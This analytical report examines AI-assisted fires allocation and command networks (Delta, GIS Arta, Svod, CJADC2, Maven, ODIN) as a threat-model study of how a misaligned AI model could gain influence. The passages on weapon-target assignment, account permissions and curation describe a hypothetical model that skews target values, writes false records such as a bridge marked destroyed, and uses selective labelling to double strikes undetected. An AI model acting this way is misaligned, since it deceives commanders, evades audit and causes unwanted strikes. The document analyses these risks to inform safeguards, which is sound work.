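Merging groups would remove the limit on size. Two groups that use the same message format can hold one auction as soon as they come within radio range, so the main thing keeping them apart may be a network setting. The Pentagon is working towards common formats for good reasons. U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026)|

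 briefing calls for common software and common control networks across the service's robots, and the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* puts one office in charge of integrating every crewless programme.

If ten groups of ten drones merged, the software could move 30 of them from one valley to another because it scored the second valley's tasks more highly. Before the merger, an officer would have made that choice by assigning each group an area. The same algorithm that sent drone A to the crossroads would now be allocating forces across many units, which is command-level authority. An army can also give software that authority without merging any groups, by letting it match guns and drones to targets across a whole front.

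## Automated allocation of fires in Ukraine

Fires allocation means matching available weapons to targets. It is a large part of command along a front of hundreds of kilometres, because it determines which enemy units are attacked. Ukraine's main tool for this is Delta, a family of programs that share one digital map. A volunteer group called Aerorozvidka began Delta to support fighters in the Donbas, and the Ministry of Defence took it over in 2023, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* Delta now carries much of the information that commanders need to allocate fires, but people still do most of the allocating.

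### From a drone's camera to the damage check

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a vehicle. Its video goes into Vezha, the part of Delta that handles live footage. James Andreasen, a U.S. Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, writes in Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* that an operator may have 30 feeds on screen, chosen from a much larger number. In his account, an image-recognition program called Avengers searches the connected feeds in the background and flashes an alert beside the one that shows the vehicle. The ministry says that Avengers identifies 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, which would leave people to spot the other 30 per cent unaided.

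A person then reviews the alert and classifies the object as far as the evidence allows, which may be only "car" or "unknown". Publishing the object to the map creates a record with coordinates, a time, an image and the name or handle of whoever reported it. Everyone with access to that map layer can see the record immediately.

In Andreasen's account, Delta does not choose the weapon. Drone crews check whether they have the range, payload and time to attack. The commander responsible for the area, who often already has the authority to engage, uses whichever weapon is available. Higher commanders set priorities and restrictions beforehand and can step in to redirect the effort.

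*Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), describes one attack. In an underground command post, a red frame appeared on a video screen around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged the soldier's coordinates, which marked his position on a map that every nearby unit could see, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first missed. The officer then shared the soldier's position, along with footage of the failed strike, with drone crews in two other units, who could make their own attempts.

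Delta also keeps a history of each target. Another officer showed the reporters the record of a Russian howitzer, which listed when Ukrainian forces first saw it, how often they had attacked it and with which units. The next unit can use this record to avoid wasting ammunition on a gun that is already disabled. But a false report that the howitzer was disabled could lead units not to attack it.

### How far each system goes

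Ukrainian gunners also use Kropyva, which began as a ballistic calculator, a program that works out how to aim a gun at a given point. ukrainesarmsmonitor's *Combat software in the service of…* summarises a May 2025 report on combat software, for which the Ukrainian security expert Kateryna Aniskina studied Kropyva. It has hundreds of thousands of users, who can mark targets on a map that works offline. It passes data quickly inside a unit but not to neighbouring battalions, and it has no command functions. CSIS reported in 2024 that Kropyva and Delta shared data but were not fully integrated.

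GIS Arta comes closer to choosing the weapon. Its developers drew on the fighting in the Donbas and finished it before the 2022 invasion. A user selects a target on a touchscreen and the program highlights the artillery batteries within range, according to New America's *How Ukraine's “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia*. It also takes into account which ammunition suits the target, so it might match a mortar team with soldiers in the open. It can coordinate guns in several places against one target. *Ukraine Conflict*, a trade-press article from June 2022, describes a slightly larger role, in which the software sends each request for fire to the nearest available weapons. These descriptions may be out of date. In a ministry survey of about 10,000 service members that Aniskina cites, the three most-used systems were Delta, Kropyva and an air-defence program, not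 GIS Arta.

Newer Ukrainian software automates more of the work. In April 2026 the company Antabos presented KRIP-A, which calculates firing data and lets a command post control howitzers remotely. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A* (2026) reports that some Ukrainian guns already use it, and that the company claims it cuts the cost of hitting a target by about 30 per cent. NATO's Allied Command Transformation and the Ukrainian armed forces have built a prototype called "Model No. 32", which writes plans for artillery operations. According to UNN's *Ukraine and NATO have developed AI models for predicting UAV attacks*, the model takes in data on the available weapons, ammunition and firing positions, discards options that logistics or ballistics rule out, and ranks the rest. Ukrainian forces have received it for testing.

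Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced a counterpart to Delta called Svod in August 2025, and military units were due to start trials that autumn. Outsiders know little about it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* leaves open whether Svod is a new design or a reworking of older projects, one of which reportedly had unreliable data links and poor resistance to electronic warfare. *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, a short paper from NATO's command and control centre (C2COE), concludes from public reports that Svod mainly filters data and sets target priorities, which commanders can ignore.

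Russia's Glaz/Groza software, which has been in use for longer, calculates how to aim guns at targets that people choose. According to CSIS, a drone operator marks a target with one click in Glaz, which sends the coordinates to a colleague's tablet running Groza. Groza works out the range and angles from stored firing tables, and an officer sends them to the guns. When the first round lands, the operator marks the point of impact and Groza calculates the correction.

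| System | What the software does | What it suggests | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Carries video and shares map records | Possible targets, through Avengers | What to publish, which weapon to use, whether to strike again |
| Kropyva | Calculates aim and shares marked targets within a unit | Firing data | Target, gun and moment of firing |
| GIS Arta | Collects sightings and passes on requests for fire | Batteries in range and suitable ammunition | Target, and whether to fire |
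| Svod, as reported | Merges and filters data | Which targets matter most | Whether to follow the suggestion, and with what weapon |

### The weapon-target assignment problem

Software that allocated fires by itself would have to solve some version of the weapon-target assignment problem. Each target has a value, which is a number for how much its destruction is worth, and each weapon has some probability of destroying each target. The best plan is the one that leaves the least enemy value standing on average:

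expected value left = (value of target 1 × its chance of survival) + (value of target 2 × its chance of survival) + …

If two guns fire at the same target and their shots are independent, the target's chance of survival is the first gun's chance of failing to destroy it multiplied by the second's.

Suppose target 1 is a fuel convoy worth 10 and target 2 is a radar worth 6. Gun A destroys the convoy with probability 0.8 and the radar with probability 0.5. Gun B's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. Each gun has time to attack one target. The table shows the expected target value remaining after each plan, first with the convoy worth 10 and then with its value cut to 1.

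| Plan | Convoy worth 10 | Convoy worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A at convoy, B at radar | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.5 = **5** | 1 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.5 = 3.2 |
| B at convoy, A at radar | 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.5 = 7 | 1 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.5 = 3.4 |
| Both at convoy | 10 × 0.08 + 6 = 6.8 | 1 × 0.08 + 6 = 6.08 |
| Both at radar | 10 + 6 × 0.25 = 11.5 | 1 + 6 × 0.25 = **2.5** |

Initially, the best plan is to fire A at the convoy and B at the radar. Somebody then reclassifies the convoy as empty lorries, which lowers its value to 1. The best plan is now to fire both guns at the radar, which leaves the convoy untouched. If the lorries were in fact full, the new plan leaves a surviving target value of 11.5 instead of 5, although nobody ordered either gun to spare them.

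False hit probabilities can have the same effect. If the convoy is still worth 10 but the software's records give each gun only a 10 per cent chance of destroying it, both guns should again fire at the radar. This kind of error may be corrected slowly or not at all, because once the software stops assigning guns to convoys, nobody collects the results that would show that the estimate is wrong.

Whoever sets the values and hit probabilities therefore steers the fires without choosing any single shot. The model that favoured radars when it drafted air tasking orders could have a lot of influence over the fires if it set these numbers. Each assignment would be the correct solution to the problem as the model had set it, so an officer who checked the arithmetic would find no mistake and would have to ask why the convoy was given a value of only 1.

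A small distortion may not change the best plan, which in this example stays the same for any convoy value between about 1.9 and 25. But with hundreds of guns and targets, some pairings would be nearly tied, and a slight change in value would switch them. The whole plan would also be hard for people to check, since even 20 guns and 20 targets allow about 10²⁶ plans.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the systems now in use. If GIS Arta simply sends each request to the nearest available gun, it needs no target values, and the power lies with whoever enters the targets and lists the guns as available. In Delta, target values come mostly from commanders' orders and judgement, though the points that units exchange for equipment also give crews a reason to prefer some targets. Model No. 32 ranks whole plans, so its designers must have decided what makes one plan better than another.

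### Speed and scale

Almost everyone who has used these systems reports that they save time. A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that the first artillery rounds used to come at least 20 minutes after a unit reported an enemy position, and now come after three to five. New America puts GIS Arta's best time from acquiring a target to a fire mission at 30 to 45 seconds. *Ukraine Conflict* mentions reports that some response times fell from 20 minutes to under one. Aniskina reports that ARMOR, another aiming program, cuts an engagement from about 30 minutes to between five and seven.

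Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, made a much larger claim in Business Insider's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking*, saying that before Delta, passing on the data for a strike could take up to 72 hours. That is presumably a worst case. The Khartiia figure is more useful because it covers a defined interval and comes from someone who works with the system, but it describes one unit's experience. None of these figures measures whether the faster strikes hit the right targets.

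In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, a force that included ten Ukrainian drone specialists using Delta carried out simulated attacks that eliminated two battalions in a day, according to CEPA's *The Heart of War*. The result reflects the crews' experience as much as their software.

Official figures for Delta's use have risen quickly. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry* (2025) reported more than 200,000 registered users in December 2025, 100,000 of whom had joined that year. Myronenko put verified hits at 2,500 a day at the time. By June 2026 the daily average was above 6,600, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. The monthly total rose from 105,798 in January to 200,218 in June.

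These counts are based on what units record, and they include shelters and intercepted drones. Some of the rise since January may be due to longer days and better flying weather. The ministry's statement also gives a total of 820,000 engagement reports for the past year. If the monthly total rose steadily from January to June, those six months alone would come to about 900,000, so the ministry is probably counting different things in the two figures.

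The growth of Mission Control, the Delta module in which crews plan and log drone missions, is even harder to interpret. LB.ua's *Міноборони* (2026) reports that troops entered more than 1.8 million results in September, against about 196,000 a month at the start of the year. The ministry replaced paper reports on drone missions with entries in Mission Control in early 2026, which probably explains most of the increase.

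By 1 October, Mission Control held records of more than three million strike missions. The ministry wants to use them to compare methods and plan later missions, so they would be a natural source of hit probabilities for any future program that allocates fires.

The map has also become too big for anyone to read. CSIS reported in 2024 that users added more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. The ministry now counts over eight million new objects a month, about three every second, although this figure may not be limited to enemy objects.

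### Limits on what a misaligned system could do

Local commanders can ignore a suggested battery or attack a target that the software ranks low, and some formations build their own software. 7th Rapid Response Corps' *“Prometheus” brings firepower* (2026) describes one corps' new system for directing its artillery and tracking its ammunition. Because the army uses so many programs, a false target value in one of them would not reach every gun.

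Soldiers also talk to each other outside the software. One duty officer whom Méheut and Konovalova observed wore three headsets. CSIS found in 2024 that technical problems were holding back the use of Delta's own messaging service. Two years later, UA.News' *У бойовій системі DELTA запрацювало відстеження доставки майна на позиції* described a trial module meant to replace scattered messenger posts and phone calls about deliveries. Many Russian units kept using Discord, a chat platform made for gamers, after their government banned it in 2024. Such channels can be insecure and leave poor records, but they make deception harder, because a call to the crew that saw the target may expose a false entry on the map.

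Jamming can cut a unit off from the map. Delta keeps its data on servers abroad, which protects it from Russian missiles but makes users depend on an internet connection, often through Starlink. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian technology charity Dignitas, told CEPA that Delta and Kropyva can both work offline. But an offline crew relies on information that may be hours old. NATO C2COE expects Svod to be vulnerable too if it depends on central servers or satellite links. While a unit is disconnected, a misaligned system can't send it new instructions, but headquarters can't correct the instructions it already has either.

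Ammunition limits the total damage, since no program can fire shells that a battery does not have. Scarcity also makes the choice of priorities more important. In the worked example, the convoy would not be attacked if the army had only two guns and the convoy's value were falsely set to 1. An army with two guns of each type should still send one A gun against the convoy at that value, because further shots at the radar would add little.

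The data are poor, and Andreasen wants units to train with stale tracks, duplicate reports, conflicting classifications and decoys. These problems could upset a misaligned system's plans as easily as a commander's, but they would also make the system's deliberate errors harder to tell from mistakes caused by bad data.

Ukraine is removing some of these obstacles for sound military reasons. In August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then the defence minister, said that Delta would become "the only source for all data exchange" in the armed forces, according to Janes. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (2025) reports that higher headquarters can use Mission Control to assign areas to drone units and manage their flight paths. The ministry's AI centre has since connected a chatbot called SPECTR to Delta, and the centre's head told Méheut and Konovalova in August 2026 that commanders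 would soon be able to test it when planning attacks. Germany signed a letter of intent in November that would eventually let its forces use Delta, according to Reuters' *German military seeks to make use of Kyiv's Delta analysis tool*. A single source of data would save soldiers from copying coordinates between devices, but a false report that a howitzer was out of action could then mislead every unit within its range.

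## Joint command networks and concentrated access

Ukraine built Delta for one war on one front. Since 2019, the United States has been trying to connect all of its armed services in a similar way, under the name joint all-domain command and control (JADC2). "Joint" means several services act together, and the domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. In 2023 the Pentagon added "combined", the military term for working with allies, making the abbreviation CJADC2.

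GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, an audit published in April 2025, describes CJADC2 as a concept rather than a product that can be bought. Officials first promoted it with the goal of connecting every sensor to every shooter, so that an Air Force drone that spotted a missile launcher could send the position straight to an Army rocket battery. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regard this goal as unrealistic.

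The current aim is broader and less clearly defined. A requirements document from October 2024 lists 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform. Some concern information, such as tracking targets continuously. Others are close to command itself: generating courses of action and selecting the best, managing rules of engagement, sending orders to subordinate commanders and directing allied forces. GAO's summary of the list doesn't specify how much of the selecting and directing people would do.

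### Why the systems could not exchange data

For decades each service bought equipment to suit its own needs, from contractors whose designs were often proprietary. Programs normally exchange data through an application programming interface (API), an access point for other software. Many of the Pentagon's systems have non-standard APIs. Contractors own some of the APIs and can stop the government from connecting anything new. Data also come in different formats and at different classification levels.

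Analysts in operations centres make up for this by turning from screen to screen, collecting data from several systems and typing them into another, which the Pentagon calls "swivel chair" analysis. The practice is slow, and GAO understandably treats it as a problem to remove, but it is also a crude safeguard. An analyst who retypes a ship's position may notice that it puts the ship on dry land, and a faulty program with access to one system cannot change the data in the others.

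### Four layers

The design of the Army's newer network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), shows how one platform can reach many units. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers: a transport layer of radios and satellite links, an infrastructure layer of computers and storage, a data layer that holds information in a common form, and an application layer with the tools soldiers use, including a shared map.

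Suppose a drone team reports that a bridge is passable. The report travels by radio to the data layer, and the artillery, engineering and supply applications all show the bridge as passable. An officer's order to cross it can travel back along the same links. Permissions determine what each account can see and change. Under an approach called zero trust, the network checks every person and program that asks for access, even those already inside it.

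The Army asked for about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026. Only $355 million of that, about 11 per cent, was for data and applications, while radios and other transport equipment took $1.7 billion. An AI system would have most of its influence in the data and application layers, which are the two cheapest, so a programme's budget is a poor guide to how much authority it might give to software.

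NGC2 is far from complete. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps with it by the end of fiscal year 2032, but GAO found no detailed schedule of which units would get it each year and no estimate of its lifetime cost. Equipping the first division costs more than $1 billion.

### Maven's growth since 2017

The Maven Smart System has spread much faster. Project Maven began in 2017 with software that detected and labelled objects and people in drone and satellite images, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Palantir built the Smart System for the project to combine such images with other intelligence on a digital map. According to ExecutiveGov, users can identify a target, compare ways of attacking it and follow the result without switching programs.

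In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract for Maven worth up to $480 million, which initially covered five of the 11 commands that run US operations worldwide. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 all 11 commands used Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon has requested more than $1.5 billion to widen access to it, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, which cites DefenseScoop. The request for that one year exceeds the contract's five-year limit, although Congress may not approve all of it.

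On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo making the Maven Smart System a program of record, which gives it its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year plan. DefenseScoop obtained the memo, and Reuters reviewed it for a report that Newsmax published as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Feinberg wanted the change complete by the end of September. He ordered the Pentagon's AI office to take over oversight within 30 days from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, and gave the Army responsibility for future contracts. According to Palantir, an older part of Maven became a program of record at the imagery agency in 2023, so the new status matters mainly for the platform that commanders use.

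The memo makes Maven harder to remove. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that it is now "in as permanent a position as a program can get". The memo may also make Maven easier to supervise. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that the services had provided no formal training on Maven because it lacked this status. She thinks having very little structure helped Maven grow so quickly.

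The Marine Corps is one example of how access to Maven has widened. In August 2025 it bought a licence that covered only named commands, and only on the Pentagon's secret-level network, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps*. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in a single month in the summer of 2026. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that an agreement of 1 October lets every command in the service, including the reserves, use it on any applicable network. People still get accounts only in the domains they are authorised to enter.

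Maven is also replacing other software. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said in September that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" of the military's data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). His figure was imprecise, and he is the official responsible for Maven, but even six would be significant because each closure leaves staff with one fewer independent source for checking Maven's data. Stanley's office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, but ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its programmes continue unchanged.

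NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 for the headquarters that run its operations. Less is public about Chinese equivalents. The Pentagon has described a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which a network using AI would find weak points in American forces and direct joint strikes at them, but this description reveals little about working software. *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military uses Maven to drive its intelligent transformation"), an October 2026 article from the Chinese military's official newspaper, carried by 中国军网, covers Maven's weaknesses as well as its successes. It argues that jamming and camouflage reduce Maven's accuracy, that storing so much secret data together is a security hazard, and that the volume of output may overload commanders. The newspaper has an interest in finding faults, but American auditors and analysts raise some similar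 concerns.

### What an account allows

A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that they would be watching whether Maven remained a platform for sharing information or became one for command and control, which they called "two fundamentally different things". For an AI agent (software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal), the difference depends on its account's permissions.

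Four permissions matter most. An account with permission to read can see data, such as the positions of units. Permission to recommend lets it make proposals to a person, permission to write lets it change the shared record that other people and programs use, and permission to issue tasks lets it send orders to units or machines.

Suppose the air force, still trying to cut the invader's supply route, gives an account to the model that values destroying radars for its own sake. The table shows what the model could do with each permission.

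| Permission | What the model could do | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Learn which squadrons have spare aircraft and which officers approve drafts quickly | It has no way to act on what it learns |
| Recommend | Propose an attack on another radar | An officer rejects the proposal |
| Write | Record a damaged bridge as destroyed | Somebody compares the record with recent images |
| Issue tasks | Send two aircraft to a radar | The crews question the order, or a commander notices where they are going |

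An agent that could only read would be harmless but nearly useless, so in practice most agents can also make recommendations. An officer's power to reject a recommendation then matters a great deal, but it weakens as the number of recommendations grows. The targeting team of one Army corps told GAO that it had processed 55 targets a day in support of an operation, and thought that advanced AI might raise this to 5,000, or about one every 17 seconds around the clock.

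Write access is dangerous because it lets a model redirect forces without giving an order. If the model marks a bridge as destroyed, planners will stop sending aircraft there, which frees some to attack radars. No officer rejects this change, because nobody sees that a choice has been made. If the model instead ordered an attack on a radar, the order would go to particular people who could ask why.

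Permission to write to the record might be more useful to a patient misaligned system than permission to issue tasks. Permission to issue tasks is more useful when the orders go to machines that do not question them, or when a crisis is over before anyone consults the record. In either case, the danger grows when one account can both recommend strikes and record their results. Splitting these jobs between two accounts helps only if different models use the accounts.

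All Marine Corps units must already file their situation reports through ODIN, an application in Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates use of new digital app for SITREPs* (2026). Seapower's *U.S. Marine Corps Announces Full Transition to ODIN Reporting System* reports that the service has made ODIN its "official and authoritative platform" for operational reporting. People file these reports, and having a single official version should prevent much confusion. But an AI agent with permission to correct or merge the reports could change what headquarters believed about every unit in the service, and headquarters would have no other official version to check against.

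The Pentagon plans to use more AI agents. Its January 2026 AI strategy includes Agent Network, a project to develop agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Swarm Forge, the drone project tested that year, is part of the same strategy.

Office software is moving in a similar direction. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for AI models, began with chat, document searches and similar functions. The Marine Corps notice *MARADMIN 018/26* lists what the service expects next: use on more highly classified networks, access to Marine Corps data, tools for building agents, and API access. Each addition would reasonably help staff with routine work, but together they could let a unit build an agent that reads operational data and passes its results to other programs. The notice requires users to verify every output and holds them accountable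 for what they produce with it, but these requirements don't limit the agent's account.

The simplest way to set up an agent is to let it act through its user's account. It then has every permission the user has, including those its task does not require, and any record of its actions carries the user's name. A separate account with narrower permissions takes more work to create, but the staff could cancel it without locking out an officer. They could also let the agent write only to a draft area, so that nothing it wrote entered the shared record until a person published it. Ukrainian staff do something like this when they review an Avengers alert before putting the object on Delta's map.

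### The same model in many headquarters

The danger also depends on how many headquarters use the same model. Suppose all 11 commands use one biased model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of noticing the bias in any week. A single command would take 20 weeks on average to notice it. With 11 commands looking independently, the chance that at least one notices each week is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43 per cent, so the first would notice after 2.3 weeks on average.

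If that command warns the others immediately, the model will have done about 26 command-weeks of biased work (11 × 2.3), only slightly more than the 20 it would have done in one command alone. If each command has to find the bias for itself, the average total is 220.

Wide use of one model could therefore do little extra damage, provided that headquarters tell each other about faults. GAO's findings give reason to doubt that they would. The Pentagon's AI office runs experiments about every three months to try new ways of sharing data, and officials say these have gone well. U.S. Central Command reported a tenfold increase in the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. But the lessons did not spread widely, and some important officials hardly knew about the experiments. If commands fail to pass on their successes, they may be even slower to report a vague suspicion about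 a model.

The calculation also assumes that the bias causes steady, modest harm. A model that behaved well until a major war began would mislead all 11 commands in the same week, and no command would have unaffected staff to lend to the others.

A single platform can offer several models, as GenAI.mil does with products from Google, OpenAI and xAI, so a headquarters that doubted one model could put the same question to another. Eleven separate platforms that all used the same model would provide much less protection if that model were misaligned. Reuters described Maven's use of Claude as a possible complication after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The department had found that it might be dependent on one model inside a system it was about to make permanent.

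It may also depend on one company. Officials from several organisations told GAO that the Pentagon could become locked in to certain suppliers, unable to change them without great cost or disruption. They worried about the AI office's use of one contractor's AI software in its experiments. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop thought making Maven the main command platform would lock the Pentagon in "for a decade".

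Dependence on a supplier affects how easily the armed forces could recover from a misaligned model, though it does not itself give the model any authority. If Palantir could swap the model and leave the map and data in place, recovery might take days. If only one model worked well with the platform, commanders might keep using it despite their doubts. The Army is trying to avoid this kind of dependence with NGC2. Anduril supplies the prototype software for one division and Lockheed Martin for another, and the Army intends all units to have access to the same data capabilities whichever software they choose. Comparing results from the two programs could then reveal errors of analysis, but a false entry in shared data would affect both.

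### Obstacles to a single network

Classification levels still divide the American armed forces' data. The services can classify their own information, but GAO found that this does not give them authority to move it between levels. A misaligned model on the secret network therefore could not simply read or alter top-secret files. This separation is a strong barrier to a single agent, but a weaker one when copies of the same model run on several networks. Maven is now available to Marines on several networks, so copies of a model could run on each of them and favour the same targets without exchanging any data.

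Allied networks also have legal barriers. The United States may have agreements to share data with Australia and with Japan, but it cannot put both in the same network unless they have agreed to share with each other. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (July 2025), an audit of this part of the effort, recommended that the department set minimum standards for releasing a shared system and rules for labelling the data in it. Without consistent labels, software cannot reliably determine which ally may see which file.

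Rivalry between the services has been just as effective. GAO's 2025 audit lists eight American commands with their own data-integration projects, as well as separate programmes in the Air Force, Army and Navy. The services tend to pay for their own priorities before joint ones. The Washington Times (2026) reports a later GAO finding that a system for coordinating attacks across services had languished after trials with Indo-Pacific Command. This was probably the Joint Fires Network, which GAO had said in the 2025 audit was on its way to becoming a program of record. The Air & Space Forces Association, in *Optimizing the Management Structure for the Development of CJADC2*, asks whether the Pentagon's AI office has enough power to integrate such different programmes.

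In April 2025 GAO concluded that the Pentagon had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or to measure its progress. GAO made three recommendations and still listed all of them as open in late July 2026. Going by these audits, the armed forces are too fragmented for a misaligned AI to control from any one account.

That was a fair description in 2025. But the audits measure progress against an official plan, and much of the integration since then has come from commands adopting Maven, which can spread even if the plan stalls. The AI office told GAO that it would connect separate data stores rather than create a single one for the whole department. An agent would then need permission from many owners, which is an obstacle as long as they decide independently. In his memo, Feinberg asked for a plan that might put one manager in charge of all CJADC2 work, with Maven under the same office.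 The former official supported this because it would make somebody accountable, but it would also make it easier for one decision to widen an agent's permissions everywhere.

Audit logs could reveal how an agent had used its permissions, because they record which account read or changed each item, and when. Investigators could find out who had marked the bridge as destroyed, but they would first need a reason to look, since a false entry looks much like the thousands of legitimate corrections around it. Officials say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading them would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days. Searching a log of activity on that scale would require another program, which would be unreliable if it ran on the same model it was supposed to monitor.

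## AI control over what commanders see

A model that chooses which entries commanders see needs no authority over forces to influence military action, because the commanders give the orders themselves. If the entries are all true, an investigator will find nothing false, whereas a model that records a damaged bridge as destroyed leaves a false entry.

The common operational picture is the shared display of friendly forces, enemy forces and events that commanders rely on. *Proposing a Common Operational Picture for Joint Operational Practitioners*, an article for Canadian officers, notes that Canada's joint doctrine often uses the term but rarely examines it. A 2018 Canadian definition begins "a shared and dynamic representation of information that can be tailored". If software tailors the picture for each user, it is no longer fully shared, and two headquarters may not realise they are looking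 at different versions.

### How the picture is made

Suppose a drone and a ground radar each report a lorry on the same road, at positions 700 metres apart. The drone's positions are typically off by 300 metres and the radar's by 500, which gives a combined error of about 580 metres. Errors of that size could easily put two reports of the same lorry 700 metres apart, so the software will probably merge them. If there were two lorries, the map will then show only one.

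Merging reports also determines which unit's version everyone sees. In a manual on the data links between American units, the Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that algorithms and rules on reporting responsibility determine which of the units tracking an object reports its position to the network. The shared position is then only as accurate as that unit's sensor.

Failing to remove a duplicate report can do as much harm. Suppose 30 per cent of the vehicles on the road are hostile, and crews report a gun barrel twice as often on hostile vehicles as on harmless ones. One such report raises the probability that the vehicle is hostile to 46 per cent. If the report arrives by two routes and the software counts it as two sightings, the probability rises to 63 per cent. A commander who attacks when the probability reaches 50 per cent would then attack because the software had counted one report twice.

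Software must also choose between rival explanations of the same data. The *Data Fusion Lexicon*, a glossary for people who combine sensor data, defines ambiguity resolution as discarding an alternative once enough data shows it is untenable. If the software discards an explanation too early, the commander may see only one and have no sign that there was another.

| Step | What the software can settle | Example |
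|---|---|---|
| Merge reports and remove duplicates | Whether two reports describe one object | Maven combines drone and satellite images with other intelligence on one map |
| Assign identities | What the object is | Ukraine's Avengers marks suspected vehicles in video, and a person classifies them |
| Score confidence | How sure to be before calling something a target | Swarm Forge seeks software that can change this threshold during a mission |
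| Rank items | What a busy officer sees first | Russia's Svod reportedly suggests which targets matter most |
| Write summaries | Which facts and doubts reach the next headquarters | ODIN combines units' reports on a dashboard |

The Marine Corps' reporting tool, ODIN, moved much of this work to software at once. Marine units used to write situation reports in prose, and the headquarters at each level combined them by hand. Since July 2026, Marines have entered structured data instead (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). AI adds up the figures on personnel, equipment and supplies for a dashboard that updates continuously. ODIN also fills in some entries automatically from other databases (U.S. Marine Corps, 2026).

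This should save a lot of time, and the old method also lost information because each headquarters shortened what it received. But a form only records answers to the questions its designers included. A company commander writing prose could mention that the lorries run but the drivers haven't slept for two days. A form with no place for that remark would show only that the lorries are ready. The Marine Corps also says that ODIN turns scattered data into "actionable insights", which could mean anything from a bar chart to a recommendation.

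### Influence through curation

Influence through curation means changing a decision by choosing what information the decision-maker sees, in what order and in what words. In a review of the economics of persuasion, Kamenica (2019) distinguishes three ways to influence what people do: changing their incentives, making an action easier, and giving them information. Software that only prepares what commanders see can influence them only by giving them information.

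Ranking can have the same effect as omission. If 200 contacts appear overnight and an officer has time to examine only the top 20, the contact in 21st place goes unexamined. Wording can also hide doubt. When the American analyst used AI to turn a chatbot's guess about a Chinese ship's cargo into a standard intelligence report, the format made the guess look like a finding.

In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) argues that power increasingly comes from "the capacity to structure choice" and not from accumulating force alone. Annett, a research fellow at the U.S. National Defense University, wants the United States to use this capacity against its adversaries. But the software that filters information for American commanders could also structure their choices.

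A commander who knows that a list is selective can allow for what is missing, so Stanford FSI's opinion essay *Who Holds the Reins?* goes too far when it equates losing control over how choices are presented with losing control over reasoning itself. Economists have worked out how much allowing for omissions protects a decision-maker.

### Doubling the strikes without a lie

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analyse a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works. They show that the prosecutor can still raise the conviction rate from 30 to 60 per cent.

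The same numbers can be applied to a headquarters. Suppose the model that values destroying radars for its own sake now only labels radar contacts. Of every 100 contacts, 30 belong to the invader and 70 are harmless, such as weather stations and fishing boats. The commander orders a strike if the probability that a contact is hostile is at least 0.5. Without further information that probability is 0.3, so the commander orders no strikes. If the model labels every contact truthfully, the commander orders 30 strikes.

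The model instead flags all 30 hostile radars and three in seven of the others, which is another 30. The commander knows this rule and works out what a flag means:

probability that a flagged contact is hostile = (0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

That barely meets the commander's standard, so the commander attacks all 60 flagged contacts. Nobody has lied, because the commander knows exactly what a flag means.

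| What the model does | Strikes | Strikes on harmless radars | Hostile radars missed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports nothing | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Labels every contact truthfully | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Flags all hostile and 3/7 of harmless contacts | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The commander makes 70 correct decisions out of 100 with the selective labels, the same number as with no labels, so the labels benefit only the model.

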